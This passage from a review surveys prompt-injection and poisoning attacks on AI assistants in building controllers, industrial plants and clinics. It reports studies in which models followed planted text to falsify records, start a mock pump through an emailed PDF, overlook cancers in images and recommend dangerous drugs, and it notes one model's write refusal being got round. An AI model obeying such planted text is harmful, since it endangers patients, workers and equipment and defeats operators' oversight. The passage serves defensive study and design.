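Zhang and colleagues point out that the detectors and the video model were never right about the same clip. Choosing the better system for each clip would give 16 of 17 correct (94%), and they suggest building a router to make that choice. But this pattern is almost inevitable when one system always acts and the other never does. To choose between them, the router would have to decide whether the scene calls for action, which is the problem it was supposed to solve.

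They also suggest that a motion sensor could detect possible falls while a language model screens out false alarms. With the models they tested, the screening step would have blocked the real alarm or questioned someone who might be unable to answer. It would be safer to send the alarm unless the resident cancels it within a short time, and to let the model add information but not cancel the alarm. This is an inference from their results, and the change would lead to more false alarms.

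### The text inside a building controller

Office buildings have many of the same attack surfaces, and their control systems also contain text that engineers wrote for one another. Much of this text travels over BACnet (Building Automation and Control networks), a worldwide standard that lets sensors, controllers and operators' screens exchange data. OPC Foundation's *Introduction to BACnet* explains that the standard represents each sensor, output or schedule as an object whose properties include text, such as a name and description, as well as the current value, units and alarm limits. Other equipment on the network can read all of these properties, so an assistant connected to BACnet can receive planted text through an ordinary data request.

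*Security and Human-Centered Assessment of BACnet-Controlled DALI Infrastructure* (Verush, 2026) shows how much those fields reveal. At a security event in Switzerland, Verush examined a Siemens controller in a test installation with no language model. Verush followed labels from an object for a room to the room's lighting, then to an object described as "Lighting command 2", and finally to a group of lamps. Verush needed diagrams and labels on the physical equipment to be confident about which lamps those were, but a building assistant may have only the text.

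The last column of this table is inferred from how an assistant would use each field.

| Field | What it normally contains | What false text might do |
|---|---|---|
| Object name | A short code for a sensor or output | Make a room sensor look like an outdoor one |
| Description | A phrase explaining what the object does | Carry an instruction, or send a command to the wrong room |
| Labels in a structured view | The links between a room and its equipment | Attach the wrong equipment to a room |
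| Units and range | The unit and the values allowed | Make a correct reading look wrong |
| Vendor and model | The maker and type of the device | Lead the assistant to the wrong manual |

Several of these attacks work without a planted instruction. For example, if someone swapped the descriptions of the lights in two rooms, an assistant asked to dim the lights in one room would dim those in the other.

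Devices differ in whether they let an outsider change a field. *Enhancing Attack Detection Capabilities in BACnet/IP Networks Using Machine-Learning Models* (2026) explains that each property has an access mode that determines whether other equipment can modify it or only read it. BACnet Secure Connect, a newer version of the standard, encrypts the connection, but encryption, like a login, does not make the text trustworthy. The OPC Foundation describes Secure Connect as still rarely used.

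Software that passes these fields to language models already exists. Glama's *brick-bacnet-mcp* describes an open-source gateway that finds the BACnet devices on a network and gives a model each object's value, units and description. The gateway uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect models to tools and data. The first version cannot change anything in the building, but it has no authentication and relies on a trustworthy local network. Glama's *trane-mcp* describes a similar connection to a commercial Trane controller, with access to alarms, schedules and stored readings.

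The BACnet gateway also labels objects using rules that match their names and units. One rule labels an object as an outdoor-air sensor if it has one of a few standard names and a temperature unit. An attacker could therefore get this official-looking label onto a meeting-room temperature sensor by giving it one of those names. The developer expects the rules to match only 30% to 50% of objects in a building they haven't been calibrated for. For the rest, a model would probably have to rely on the raw name and description.

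Models can also do this labelling. Neubauer and colleagues describe systems that translate inconsistent names into a standard vocabulary after seeing a few examples, and recommend that a person check which room and equipment each name belongs to. They recommend this for accuracy, but it could also catch a planted name before it entered the building's permanent record.

A separate project, *bacnet mcp* on PyPI, has a tool that lets a model write to BACnet devices. The tool changes an object's current value by default, but the model can name a different property. The tool's design suggests that if a device allows changes to its description, a manipulated assistant could leave text there for another assistant to read months later. These projects show that such connections are easy to build, but not how many buildings use them.

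BACnet's command priorities may limit the damage. Every command to an output has a priority, and a lower number overrides a higher one. Verush wrote a value of 50 to the lighting object at priority 8, and the controller confirmed the update, but the object already had a value of 100 at priority 2, so the new command could not take effect while the stronger one was active. A building owner could therefore give the assistant a weak priority and reserve stronger ones for safety controls. However, an assistant that relied on the confirmation might tell an engineer that the lights had dimmed when they had not, and a tester who relied on it might record an attack as successful when it had changed nothing in the room.

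As of December 2026, there appears to be no published attack on a building assistant through BACnet names, descriptions or other text fields. The closest evidence comes from Raval and colleagues, who tested planted instructions on models in a simulation of electricity grid control. Instructions in a reading's metadata made all three models leak data, while other kinds of planted instruction had mixed results. An attack through BACnet would probably work on some assistants, because the text reaches the model in much the same way, but nobody has measured how often.

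An attacker can insert text into tenant requests and contractors' notes more easily than into device names, because doing so doesn't require access to the control network. Those records also have to accept new text every day, whereas the names of sensors and lamps rarely change once a building is running. Software can therefore keep an approved copy of the device names and descriptions, give the model that copy, and take only current values from the controllers. An engineer would need to check the first copy against the actual equipment and update it whenever a contractor replaces or renames a device.

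## Factories and industrial plant

Like a building, a factory can keep an approved copy of its equipment names, but its assistants also read the datasheets, quotations and inspection notes that arrive with every delivery. Other companies write many of these documents, and other software may use what the model extracts from them. If a model copies the wrong hazard class from a chemical supplier's sheet into the stock system, the warehouse may store a drum in the wrong place, and staff may never check the original sheet again.

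Factories, power grids and waterworks rely on operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor or control physical processes. Operators usually work through supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) software, which assigns a named tag to every value in the plant, such as a tank's level or whether a pump is running.

| Surface | Who can write to it | Evidence that it can mislead an assistant |
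|---|---|---|
| Supplier datasheets and quotations | Suppliers, distributors, and anyone who can alter the file on its way | Shown in a laboratory |
| Safety data sheets | Chemical manufacturers and importers | Shown in a laboratory |
| Technicians' notes | Employees and maintenance contractors | Shown in a laboratory |
| Sensor logs | Sensors, people who can tamper with them, and network intruders | Shown in a laboratory |
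| Alarm text | Control engineers, equipment suppliers and network intruders | Inferred |
| Tag names | Control engineers, contractors who install the system, and network intruders | Inferred |
| Security knowledge bases | Security staff, companies that supply threat descriptions, and anyone with a stolen account | Shown in a laboratory |
| Email read by the same assistant | Anyone who knows the address | Shown with a real assistant and a simulated plant |

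Manufacturing researchers have been slow to examine the risk of instructions hidden in sensor logs or work orders. *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (August 2026) surveys nine projects tested in manufacturing simulators. None considered this risk, and none ran on a physical shop floor.

Normally only engineers edit tag names and alarm messages, but an intruder with the vendor's configuration software for programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the small computers that run machines, could probably rewrite them. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes a group, believed to be affiliated with Iran, that has been using such software to reach PLCs since at least March 2026, without exploiting any software flaw. An intruder with this access could also stop a machine directly, so planted text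 would mainly help to mislead the engineers who later ask an assistant what went wrong.

Plants can also buy assistants that draw on security records. SC Media's *Dragos launches AI assistant for industrial control system cybersecurity* (2026) describes EmberAI, which lets analysts ask about equipment, vulnerabilities and network activity in plain language and leaves the final decision to them. Outsiders control some of the text in network records, as they do in Pandey and Bhujang's logs, but no attack on EmberAI appears to have been made public.

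### False paperwork

In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) tested whether planted instructions could corrupt six kinds of industrial document. They gave five language models source documents and asked for structured records that other software could use.

| Task | What the model reads | What it writes | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product records | An industrial datasheet | A standard digital product record | 70.4% |
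| Quality control | An inspector's notes and a list of defect codes | An inspection report | 70.4% |
| Chemical hazards | A supplier's safety data sheet | A hazard summary | 64.0% |
| Predictive maintenance | Sensor logs and technicians' notes | A work order | 64.0% |
| Procurement | A supplier's offer | A record of whether the offer meets the requirements | 62.8% |
| Customs | A shipping manifest | Tariff codes and warnings about restricted substances | 59.0% |

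Of 3,000 attacks, 1,953 (65.1%) succeeded. Success rates varied far more by model than by task. The rate was 89.7% against Qwen2.5-7B, 85.5% against Llama 3.1 8B, 83.8% against Mistral 7B, 55.8% against GPT-4o and 10.7% against a Claude Sonnet model. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on which models the researchers chose, since the three small open models average 86% and the other two average 33%.

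It is hard to tell which version of Claude produced the result, because the model appears as "Claude 4.6 Sonnet" in the paper's list of models and as "Claude Sonnet 5" in its results. A buyer can conclude that one Claude model did much better than the other models, but not which Claude model to buy.

The planted instructions had five aims. The range in this table covers the six tasks, and the GPT-4o figure for omissions is calculated from that model's average.

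| Aim of the planted instruction | Range across tasks | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a true value with a false one | 74–97% | 100% | 45% |
| Leak information that should stay out of the record | 61–71% | 40% | 2% |
| Break the required format | 61–71% | 46% | 1% |
| Leave something out | 27–78% | about 63% | 5% |
| Ignore the task and do something else | 36–58% | 30% | 0% |

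Falsification was the most successful aim on every task. Watson and colleagues suggest that a request to correct a value looks like normal use, while a command to ignore the task looks suspicious. This fits earlier results on poisoned knowledge bases, where passages disguised as corrections worked well. As with the security logs, testing only with crude commands would make a system look safer than it is. Maintenance work orders had the highest falsification rate, at 97%, and a wrong part number or torque setting in a work order can go straight to a technician.

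The high rate of broken formats is easier to deal with. Watson and colleagues gave the models a schema that prohibited extra fields, but a model can violate a schema that is only part of its prompt. If ordinary software checked each record against the schema and rejected the failures, most of these attacks would probably end in an error message, although the software would still accept a false price in the correct field.

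### What a supplier could achieve

Watson and colleagues found that 57.0% of attacks succeeded when they hid the planted text in the source document, compared with 73.2% when they added it to the end of the prompt, perhaps because it was closer to where the model began writing. A supplier normally controls only the document, so 57.0% is the more relevant figure. Adding text to the prompt requires access to the software that assembles it, or a user who pastes in the text.

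Even the 57.0% figure applies only when the model reads the planted text. The researchers supplied the document with every request, so they tested the generation condition but not the retrieval condition. In a plant where the system searches thousands of datasheets, the altered one would first have to rank high enough to be retrieved.

A dishonest supplier may not need hidden instructions to get a false pressure rating into the product record. The supplier can print the false rating in the datasheet, and a model working as intended will copy it. Hidden instructions are more useful to the supplier when a person also reads the document, because the visible page can show the true rating while the model records the false one. They could also make the model change information from other sources, such as a competitor's quotation in the same context. Watson and colleagues recommend comparing several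 sources, which helps in all of these cases if the sources are independent, unlike a distributor's page copied from the manufacturer's datasheet.

Each of the five models generated one source document per task from a template, and the researchers reviewed and edited the documents for realism. Synthetic documents avoid exposing company secrets, but real datasheets are longer and messier, which could make planted text harder for a model to detect.

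Software scored the attacks by searching each output for known markers, such as a phrase that the planted text told the model to insert. This method is quick and consistent, but it can misjudge a careful answer. In one procurement trial, Claude reported an attempt to change a price to 0.01 USD and used the genuine total of $11,040. A search for the false price might count that warning as a successful attack. In another trial, Claude flagged a suspicious section but leaked the confidential reference number by repeating it in the warning.

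Omissions are harder still to score, because a model may leave something out by accident. The experiment included 150 runs with no attack, but Watson and colleagues did not assess whether the models' normal output was correct, so the paper cannot separate accidental omissions from induced ones. The number of trials is also unclear. Five documents, six tasks, five models, five aims, two positions and the stated three wordings would make

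5 × 6 × 5 × 5 × 2 × 3 = 4,500 trials

but the paper reports 3,000, which would fit two wordings. None of this casts doubt on the large gap between models, though differences of a few points between tasks may mean little.

### A summary that started a pump

*From Prompt to Plant Shutdown*, a July 2025 blog post by the pseudonymous security blogger veganmosfet, showed how an email could reach industrial equipment. The blogger installed an open-source connector that lets an assistant read and write tags in Siemens WinCC, a SCADA product. The test used a mock-up plant and the Claude desktop application running Claude Sonnet 4.

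In the scenario, an engineer used one assistant, Claude, for both plant data and office work. The engineer received an emailed PDF that looked like a request for a pay rise. It also contained white text on a white background, partly encoded so that a simple search for suspicious words would miss it. When the engineer asked for a summary, Claude summarised the pay request and also wrote a new value to the tag that switches on a pump.

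outsider writes the PDF → assistant reads it → assistant writes the tag → pump starts

The trigger was the engineer's routine request for a summary of an attachment. Two earlier decisions had made that request physically risky.

The first was write access. The connector could change tags as well as read them, and it stayed available while the assistant handled email. A read-only connector could not have started the pump, though the same PDF might still have distorted the summary.

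The engineer, tired of the prompts, had also clicked "always accept" on an earlier request to write a tag. That click approved all later tag writes, whichever tag the assistant changed and whatever it had just read. Without that permission, the engineer would have seen a request to start a pump immediately after asking about someone's salary, and would probably have wondered why. Someone who approves dozens of genuine tag changes a day might still approve it without checking.

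The permission would fit the work better if it covered only one tag, a limited range of values and a single task, and expired when the task ended. Separate assistants for email and plant control would give more protection, provided they shared no memory or files. Both suggestions are inferences from the scenario; the blogger advised making connections read-only by default, requiring confirmation for every action, and treating emails, PDFs and logs as hostile.

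The blog post shows that the attack worked, but not how often. The machine damage it describes is part of the story, not an observed result. A successful write does not prove that there was any physical effect, as with the lighting command that BACnet's priorities blocked. In a real plant, a controller might overwrite the value moments later, or an interlock (a safeguard that blocks unsafe combinations of actions) might keep the pump off. *PLCBench* (2026) studies whether agents can turn access to a controller into sustained physical impact.

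### Six models and one warning label

That November, the same blogger, veganmosfet, tried the idea on six models in *Models, Agents and Prompt Injections*. This time the planted text was on a web page, which a small homemade agent fetched at the user's request. All six models switched on the mock pump. The same text worked on four open models with between 4 billion and 230 billion parameters. GPT-4o needed different wording. GPT-5 took the most effort because it refused to write values without explicit permission until the blogger found a way around the refusal.

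The agent's standing instructions were to prefer safe, read-only commands unless the user explicitly asked for something else. The write tool's description warned that the tool directly controlled real industrial equipment. Neither the instruction nor the warning stopped any of the six models. The agent had no permission check, so the experiment does not show whether a confirmation screen would have helped.

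The blogger kept trying until something worked and reported no success rates, so the experiment shows that each model could fail but not how often. All six models are now more than a year old, so the experiment also cannot show how current models would do.

When the user asked what was in the control system, the tool returned every tag's name, type and value, and the agent added them all to the context. Tag names are therefore a possible attack surface, because a person who could rename a tag could add text to the model's context. The listing also makes keeping tag names secret a weaker defence. In both demonstrations the planted text named the pump's tag, which an outsider might not know, but an agent that can list the tags can find the right one. Both points are inferences, since the blogger did not plant text in a tag name or test an attack by someone who didn't know the pump's tag.

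According to the explanation one model gave after switching on the pump, the web page had presented the change as the fix for a system error. Genuine alarm messages also often describe a fault and then an action to clear it. An assistant that has to act on alarm messages would therefore find fake ones particularly hard to recognise.

The blogger concluded that the write tools should be removed from the connector and that writing should also be disabled in the SCADA software itself. Disabling it there protects the plant if someone later installs a different connector.

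### Changing a few words in a security knowledge base

A planted passage can also weaken a factory's defences without containing any instructions. Ikbarieh, Aryal and Gupta (2025), in *RAG-targeted Adversarial Attack on LLM-based Threat Detection and Mitigation Framework*, studied an intrusion-detection system for IoT networks. A conventional classifier identifies the type of attack from network traffic. The system then retrieves a description of that attack and the specifications of the device that will carry out the defence. ChatGPT-5 Thinking receives all of this and the traffic measurements, then recommends a response.

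The researchers changed only the wording of the attack descriptions in the system's knowledge base. They trained a smaller model to recognise each attack from its description, then substituted similar words until that model gave the wrong answer. They replaced the original descriptions with the altered ones and tested the system on 28 classes of attack from two public datasets, one collected from industrial and other IoT devices and the other from a smart home with 105 devices.

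One description concerned port scanning, in which an intruder probes a device's numbered network ports to see which services are running. Five substitutions, including "interfaces" for "ports", made the smaller model mistake it for a different attack. The researchers call such edits meaning-preserving, but the two words mean different things to a security engineer.

With the altered text, ChatGPT-5 Thinking still proposed sensible measures such as firewall rules. It wrote about exposed interfaces instead of clearly explaining the port scan, and it dropped a tool for detecting port scans and some of the configuration code. The researchers lowered its score from 10 to 8 out of 10.

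Across all the attacks, the average ratings fell by between 0.62 and 1.24 points:

| Dataset | Who rated the answers | Before | After | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial and other IoT devices | Eight language models | 9.85 | 9.23 | 0.62 |
| Industrial and other IoT devices | The researchers | 9.73 | 8.69 | 1.04 |
| Smart home | Eight language models | 9.69 | 8.62 | 1.07 |
| Smart home | The researchers | 9.67 | 8.43 | 1.24 |

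Ikbarieh and colleagues describe the damage as measurable but limited. One likely reason is that the prompt still contained the attack's correct name and the genuine traffic data, so the altered description could make the advice less precise but could not hide the intrusion.

The ratings may overstate even this small effect. The human experts were the researchers who had designed the attack. The template for the language-model judges always put the pre-attack answer first, and models that compare two answers can favour one position. The judges also received the original description of the attack, which could make an answer using the same terms look better.

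The study also didn't test how much harmless rewording lowers the ratings. The researchers had already generated 30 harmless rewordings of each description to train the smaller model, so they could easily have put one into the knowledge base and compared the ratings. Without that comparison, some of the drop seen with malicious wording could be normal variation between answers.

However, the experiment probably understates what an attacker with edit access could do. They could delete a recommended defence or write that a certain kind of traffic is harmless. Subtle edits help an attacker mainly when someone reviews changes by eye. Checking each description against a hash of the approved version would reveal a five-word edit as easily as a complete rewrite.

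### Supplier, correspondent and editor

These attacks cannot be ranked by their reported results, because one is a share of trials, one is a demonstration and one is a change in ratings. Comparing what each attacker needs is more useful.

| Attacker | Access needed | What else has to happen | What the test showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | A document that the plant will process | The model follows the planted text, and nobody checks the record against the source | 57.0% of attacks inside documents succeeded |
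| Outside correspondent | An email address | The assistant that reads the email can also change tags without asking | A mock pump started, with no success rate |
| Knowledge-base editor | Permission to change stored descriptions | The system detects the kind of attack whose description has changed | Ratings fell by 0.62 to 1.24 points out of 10 |

An outsider who emails the plant needs the least access, but their success depends most on the plant's design. Keeping email away from the control tools blocks this attack even if the model is easy to fool. The plant cannot cut off supplier documents in the same way, because the system exists to read them, and suppliers have a legitimate reason to send new ones every week. However, suppliers are easier to identify and sue than an anonymous emailer. This may deter a supplier more than it deters someone who has broken into the supplier's website.

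The knowledge-base editor needs the most access. A plant can restrict that access without disrupting daily work because descriptions of known attacks change slowly. If the plant buys these descriptions from an outside company, the threat model should also include that company's staff and update system.

### When the safety check reads the same false data

A common proposal for industrial agents is to have the model suggest an action and conventional software check it before it is carried out. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) tested this arrangement on a simulated electricity network with 26 solar installations. Operators cap each installation's power exports because too much can push the local voltage over its limit. Each request in the test was to relax some of those caps.

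The safety check ran a physical model of the network, but it used the same solar telemetry as the agent. For example, if the voltage limit is 1.050 times the normal level and a request would add 0.010, a true voltage of 1.045 would rise to 1.055, so the check should reject the request. If an attacker makes the voltage appear to be 1.035, the check predicts 1.045 and approves the request, because it starts from the same false reading as the agent.

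Xia assumed an attacker who controls all the solar telemetry and knows the operator's model. A check with standard error detection approved 95% of unsafe requests when the false data was designed to look statistically normal. A second design approved only 3.1% by adding the predicted rise to readings from customers' electricity meters, which arrive through a separate channel. It also rejected 22% of safe requests, all within 1% of the limit. When Xia tailored the attacks to this design, it approved 20% of unsafe requests.

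These percentages come from 1,654 requests deliberately set close to the limit, so they do not predict how often a real grid would fail. They also hold only if the attacker cannot alter the meters. The comparison is still useful for a factory. For example, before an assistant restarts a pump, a check could use a flow meter that reports through a different gateway.

Errors in documents can defeat a safety check too. Xia cites an earlier system, TwinGridShield, in which unsafe acceptances rose to 30% when the recorded ratings of power lines were 20% too high. A false rating copied from a datasheet could have the same effect, though nobody has tested the copying and the safety check together.

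Xia also put Claude models in the agent's position. The models often compared the telemetry with the independent meters without being told to, but a planted note or a mistake in the network records led them to approve unsafe requests. The enforced check blocked nearly all of these. When the agents could call the check as a tool, they did so in 93% to 100% of episodes. Making it compulsory did not reduce violations further, because the check itself missed the remaining ones.

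*NRT-Bench* (2026) tests longer attacks. It places five language-model operators in a simulated control room, where an attacker sends messages through four channels and adjusts them after each turn. It counts harm as the loss of a critical safety function in the plant simulator, so an alarming reply alone does not count. Xia identifies the plant as nuclear and reports that the attacks can cause the operators to lose such functions. The U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) announced Stormbreaker, a testbed for evaluating models and agents in power systems and other operational technology.

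### Incidents so far

No public report appears to describe a working plant harmed by text planted in its AI assistant. In the industrial incidents reported in 2026, attackers used AI as a tool. Dragos' *Adversaries leveraging public AI tools to target OT systems* (2026) describes an intruder who used Claude and GPT models while compromising Mexican government organisations and who also identified and targeted an OT environment. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026) covers a US government warning about AI-generated scripts aimed at Siemens controllers.

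A laboratory test suggests that such intrusions could be fast. Townsend (2026) reports in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* that AI models met every objective in eight scenarios in an isolated laboratory at the consulting firm Booz Allen. They got from a compromised outer system to an industrial control network in just over 16 minutes.

These cases affect which attackers a threat model should include, though they are not evidence that prompt injection works in factories. If AI makes it easier to break into a control network, more people can reach the tag names, alarm messages and security descriptions that a plant's assistant reads. Changing the stolen passwords afterwards would not remove any text the attackers had planted, so the clean-up should include restoring those records from an approved copy.

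## Clinics and medical devices

A hospital can restore a device manual from an approved copy, as a factory can with its tag names, but most of what a clinical assistant reads is too new to have one. New blood pressure readings, recent nursing notes and scans from other clinics all arrive before anyone has checked them.

*Securing the Internet of Medical Things (IoMT)* (Deb, Lupu and colleagues, 2025) follows one patient's readings through a hospital. A glucose monitor sends a reading to the patient's phone every five minutes, and the phone passes it to the manufacturer's server. The record system combines the reading with scans and other data, and a dashboard shows the result to a doctor. An attacker at any of these points could change what the doctor or an assistant reads.

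| Surface | Who can write to it | Evidence that it can mislead a model |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor and wearable readings | Patients, device makers, and intruders on the network or phone | Inferred for language models; false readings tested in simulation |
| Image pixels and metadata | Imaging centres, patients who upload pictures, and anyone who handles the file | Shown on deployed general-purpose chatbots |
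| Clinical notes | Staff, other hospitals, and software that imports or drafts notes | Shown in a laboratory |
| Patient messages | Patients, people with access to their accounts, and malicious browser software | Reported for a deployed product |
| Medical literature and stored cases | Authors, publishers, and anyone who can add to the collection | Shown in a laboratory |
| Device instructions and service manuals | Manufacturers, distributors, and staff who upload files | Inferred |

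Controls that suit an office can be dangerous in a clinic. Deb and colleagues point out that a password on a ventilator could delay staff in an emergency, and that gloves and masks prevent fingerprint and face recognition from working. A clinic may therefore have good reasons to leave some devices without a login, which makes checks further along the data path more important.

### Planting a document among medical papers

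*On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains* (Xian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024; published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025) tested whether retrievers would pick a planted document out of a large medical collection. The attacker can add documents and knows roughly what people will ask. Each planted document consists of a likely question followed by the attacker's text.

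The researchers combined three collections, three retrievers, five sets of questions and five kinds of planted information:

3 × 3 × 5 × 5 = 225 combinations

An attack counted as successful when the planted document ranked first or second. Success rates ranged from 58% to 100%, and were at least 95% in every combination that used MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. When GPT-4 reworded the questions, the rate stayed around 80% in most cases.

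The explanation lies in how the embedding moves when someone adds text to a question. If q is the question, t is the attacker's text and f gives the embedding, then

f(q ⊕ t) ≈ f(q) + v

where v is nearly at right angles to f(q). These retrievers score a document by the top line of the cosine formula, and a sideways movement adds almost nothing to that score, so the planted document scores about as well as the question would against itself. Genuine documents do much worse. With one retriever, the questions in one exam set scored an average of 3.49 against themselves but only 0.98 against their five closest textbook passages.

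Switching to cosine similarity would probably not solve the problem. Even if v were as long as f(q), the planted document would have a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the question, compared with about 0.33 for the genuine passages.

The study measured only retrieval, the first of the two conditions for poisoning, and some of the planted text was irrelevant to the questions, such as invented personal details. The 58% to 100% is therefore not a rate of wrong medical advice. To add text to PubMed, a database of biomedical abstracts, an attacker would probably have to get an article into an indexed journal first. Xian and colleagues also argue that an attacker could add text because PubMed is open to the public, but public access only lets people read it. A hospital's own collection of uploaded guidelines may be an easier target.

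Their defence compares each new document's embedding x with those of a trusted set:

s(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here μ is the average trusted embedding and Σ describes how trusted embeddings vary. A document gets a high score if it differs from the trusted set in a direction in which trusted documents vary little. The method detected nearly all the planted documents, and more than 95% of those made with PoisonedRAG. The threshold is the 95th percentile of the trusted set's own scores, so about 5% of trusted documents exceed it. If the same share of a two-million-document collection exceeded it, someone would have to review 100,000 documents.

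Lee, Jang and Choi (2026), in *MPIB*, gave 13 models documents that already contained planted medical advice. An automated judge rated 21.9% to 64.1% of answers as severely harmful for the six models with extra medical training, and 1.6% to 37.5% for the seven general models. A hospital should therefore not assume that a medical model will resist false medical text better than a general one.

When the planted text was in the user's message instead, the rates rose to between 64.2% and 98.5%. The two tests used different questions, so their rates are not exactly comparable. The researchers also counted a verdict as harmful whenever they could not parse it, and about 27% of the judge's verdicts on attacks were unusable, so the true rates may be lower.

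### Retrieving a similar scan

Some systems find a stored image that resembles the patient's scan and give the model its report. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) attacked this design in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* by adding 40 image-report pairs, less than 1% of the store. They altered the images slightly to match many common scans and made plausible changes to the reports, such as calling an acute finding chronic or delaying a follow-up. The attacker needs a sample of the stored cases but doesn't need to know which scans doctors will submit.

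Yang and colleagues measured how far the system's performance fell. On a scale where 0% is guessing and 100% is perfect, these are some of the results for GPT-5:

| Task | No attack | Under attack, with one retriever | Only cases where the system retrieved a planted pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false questions, first chest X-ray set | 93.9% | 92.0% | 87.4% |
| True-or-false questions, second chest X-ray set | 73.2% | 63.5% | 50.0% |
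| Classifying tissue samples | 92.0% | 77.4% | 0.0% |

Performance fell by an average of 8.78% across the whole experiment, which included many cases where the system never retrieved a planted pair. When it did retrieve one, performance could fall much further, partly because the system passed only one pair to the model, leaving no genuine case for comparison.

The smaller differences are less reliable because the "no attack" figures average several retrievers, while the attack figures come from one. Gemini 2.5 also scored higher on one X-ray task under attack (76.1%) than without it (72.6%).

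Yang and colleagues tried removing unusual images, removing unusual reports, and checking that each image matched its report. None of these did much to reduce how often the system retrieved planted image-report pairs. A record of who supplied each pair might work better, as the list of approved documents did for building regulations, but Yang and colleagues did not test one.

### Words inside the picture

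An attacker can also put text in the patient's own scan. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (*Nature Communications*, 2025), Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues made 594 attempts to get four models to overlook cancer in images from 18 patients, including CT scans, ultrasound and photographs of skin. They told the model to describe the organ as healthy, placing this instruction in the typed prompt, the image or the preceding image, sometimes in tiny or faint letters that a person could easily miss.

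| Model | Cancers missed without an attack | Cancers missed with an attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 67% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 51% |

The attack success rate is roughly the increase in missed cancers. Claude 3 Opus has the lowest rate partly because it missed a third of the cancers even without an attack. A buyer who compared only attack success rates would therefore choose Claude 3 Opus, although it missed more cancers than Claude 3.5 Sonnet with or without an attack.

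Clusmann and colleagues suggest that an outside imaging centre could supply the altered image, or a malicious browser extension could change the input on its way to the model. Adding a second model as a supervisor did not solve the problem. Telling the models to behave ethically helped only Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cutting the share of attacks that succeeded from 64.8% to 27.8%. Every patient had cancer, so the study did not test whether planted text could make a model report a tumour that wasn't there.

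Newer models have the same weakness. Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Dermato-Oncology*, tested Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 through their public websites on 52 images of moles and melanomas. They added one false word, "benign" or "malign", to the corner of the image, the file's metadata or both. Accuracy fell from about 60% to between 0% and 2%, while the models' stated confidence barely changed. The models repeated the same wrong answer in at least 98% of cases, so asking again would not have exposed the problem.

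Güler and colleagues describe this as a worst case because they knew every diagnosis and always planted the opposite. The models almost always repeated the planted word, so an attacker who chose between the two diagnoses at random would leave accuracy near 50%, not far below what the models achieved without an attack. Even without an attack, Gemini missed 22 of the 26 melanomas.

Software can strip most metadata from an image before sending it to a model. Text in the pixels is harder to remove because medical images often carry genuine labels. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues' *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (2026) reports tests of false text on surgical videos. A label denying any bleeding cut four models' accuracy on bleeding clips from 80–100% to 42–77%, and one claiming bleeding cut their accuracy on the other clips from 70–97% to 3–67%. When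 the researchers made the denial look like ordinary device information, GPT-o4-mini-high did no better than with the obvious label, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 93% of the time.

### Two hundred and sixteen conversations

Patients also ask chatbots for advice directly. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, 2025) simulated 216 conversations between a patient and one of three small commercial models. Each of 12 scenarios was run on each model three times with planted text and three times without. The text either steered the model towards a particular product or supplied invented research in favour of a dangerous drug.

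| Outcome | With planted text | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe recommendation at the main decision | 102 of 108 (94.4%) | 4 of 108 (3.7%) |
| GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, at that point | 36 of 36 each | Included above |
| Claude 3 Haiku, at that point | 30 of 36 (83.3%) | Included above |
| Manipulated advice still present two turns later | 75 of 108 (69.4%) | Not applicable |

The researchers also tried to get three larger models to recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended it in all five attempts, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in four. This shows that the attack is possible, but five attempts per model in one scenario are too few to compare the models.

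The paper's breakdown by severity is inconsistent. The paper classes five scenarios as extremely harmful, which would make 45 conversations with planted text, but reports 33 successes out of 36 for that group. The overall figure of 94.4% doesn't depend on this breakdown.

The 94.4% figure applies only once an attacker controls the text that reaches the model. Software inserted the planted text directly into the patient's messages, without anyone breaking into a hospital system, altering a health record or poisoning a search. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often an attacker could gain that control. It probably also overstates the danger from retrieved documents, since planted text in MPIB did much less severe harm in retrieved documents than in the user's message.

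For the larger models, the researchers simulated malicious code in the patient's browser. Code with that much access could probably also rewrite the model's reply on the screen, so it would not need to manipulate the model. Prompt injection is more useful to an attacker who can change the model's input but not its output.

The patient may sometimes be the attacker. According to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026), researchers manipulated Doctronic, a medical chatbot that handles prescription refills in a Utah pilot, into classing methamphetamine as an "unrestricted therapeutic". Axios reported that a malicious user could influence refill recommendations or medical summaries within a session. Doctronic replied that its programmes exclude controlled substances regardless of what a conversation or generated note contains. If ordinary software enforces that exclusion,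 it will still apply when the model is manipulated. But a misleading summary about a drug that isn't controlled could still reach the doctor who reviews the request.

### Notes that sound like a doctor

Clinical notes are full of opinions and recommendations, so a planted note doesn't need to contain anything that looks like a command. In *The Model Knows Better*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) added one passage to each patient record and tested whether the system switched from a correct answer to the attacker's. They compared single models with teams of AI agents that discuss a case. Discussion offers limited protection when every agent reads the same false note. The attack succeeded 52.2% of the time against a single Llama model and 60.9% against a team of Llama agents, though with Qwen the team did slightly better than the single model.

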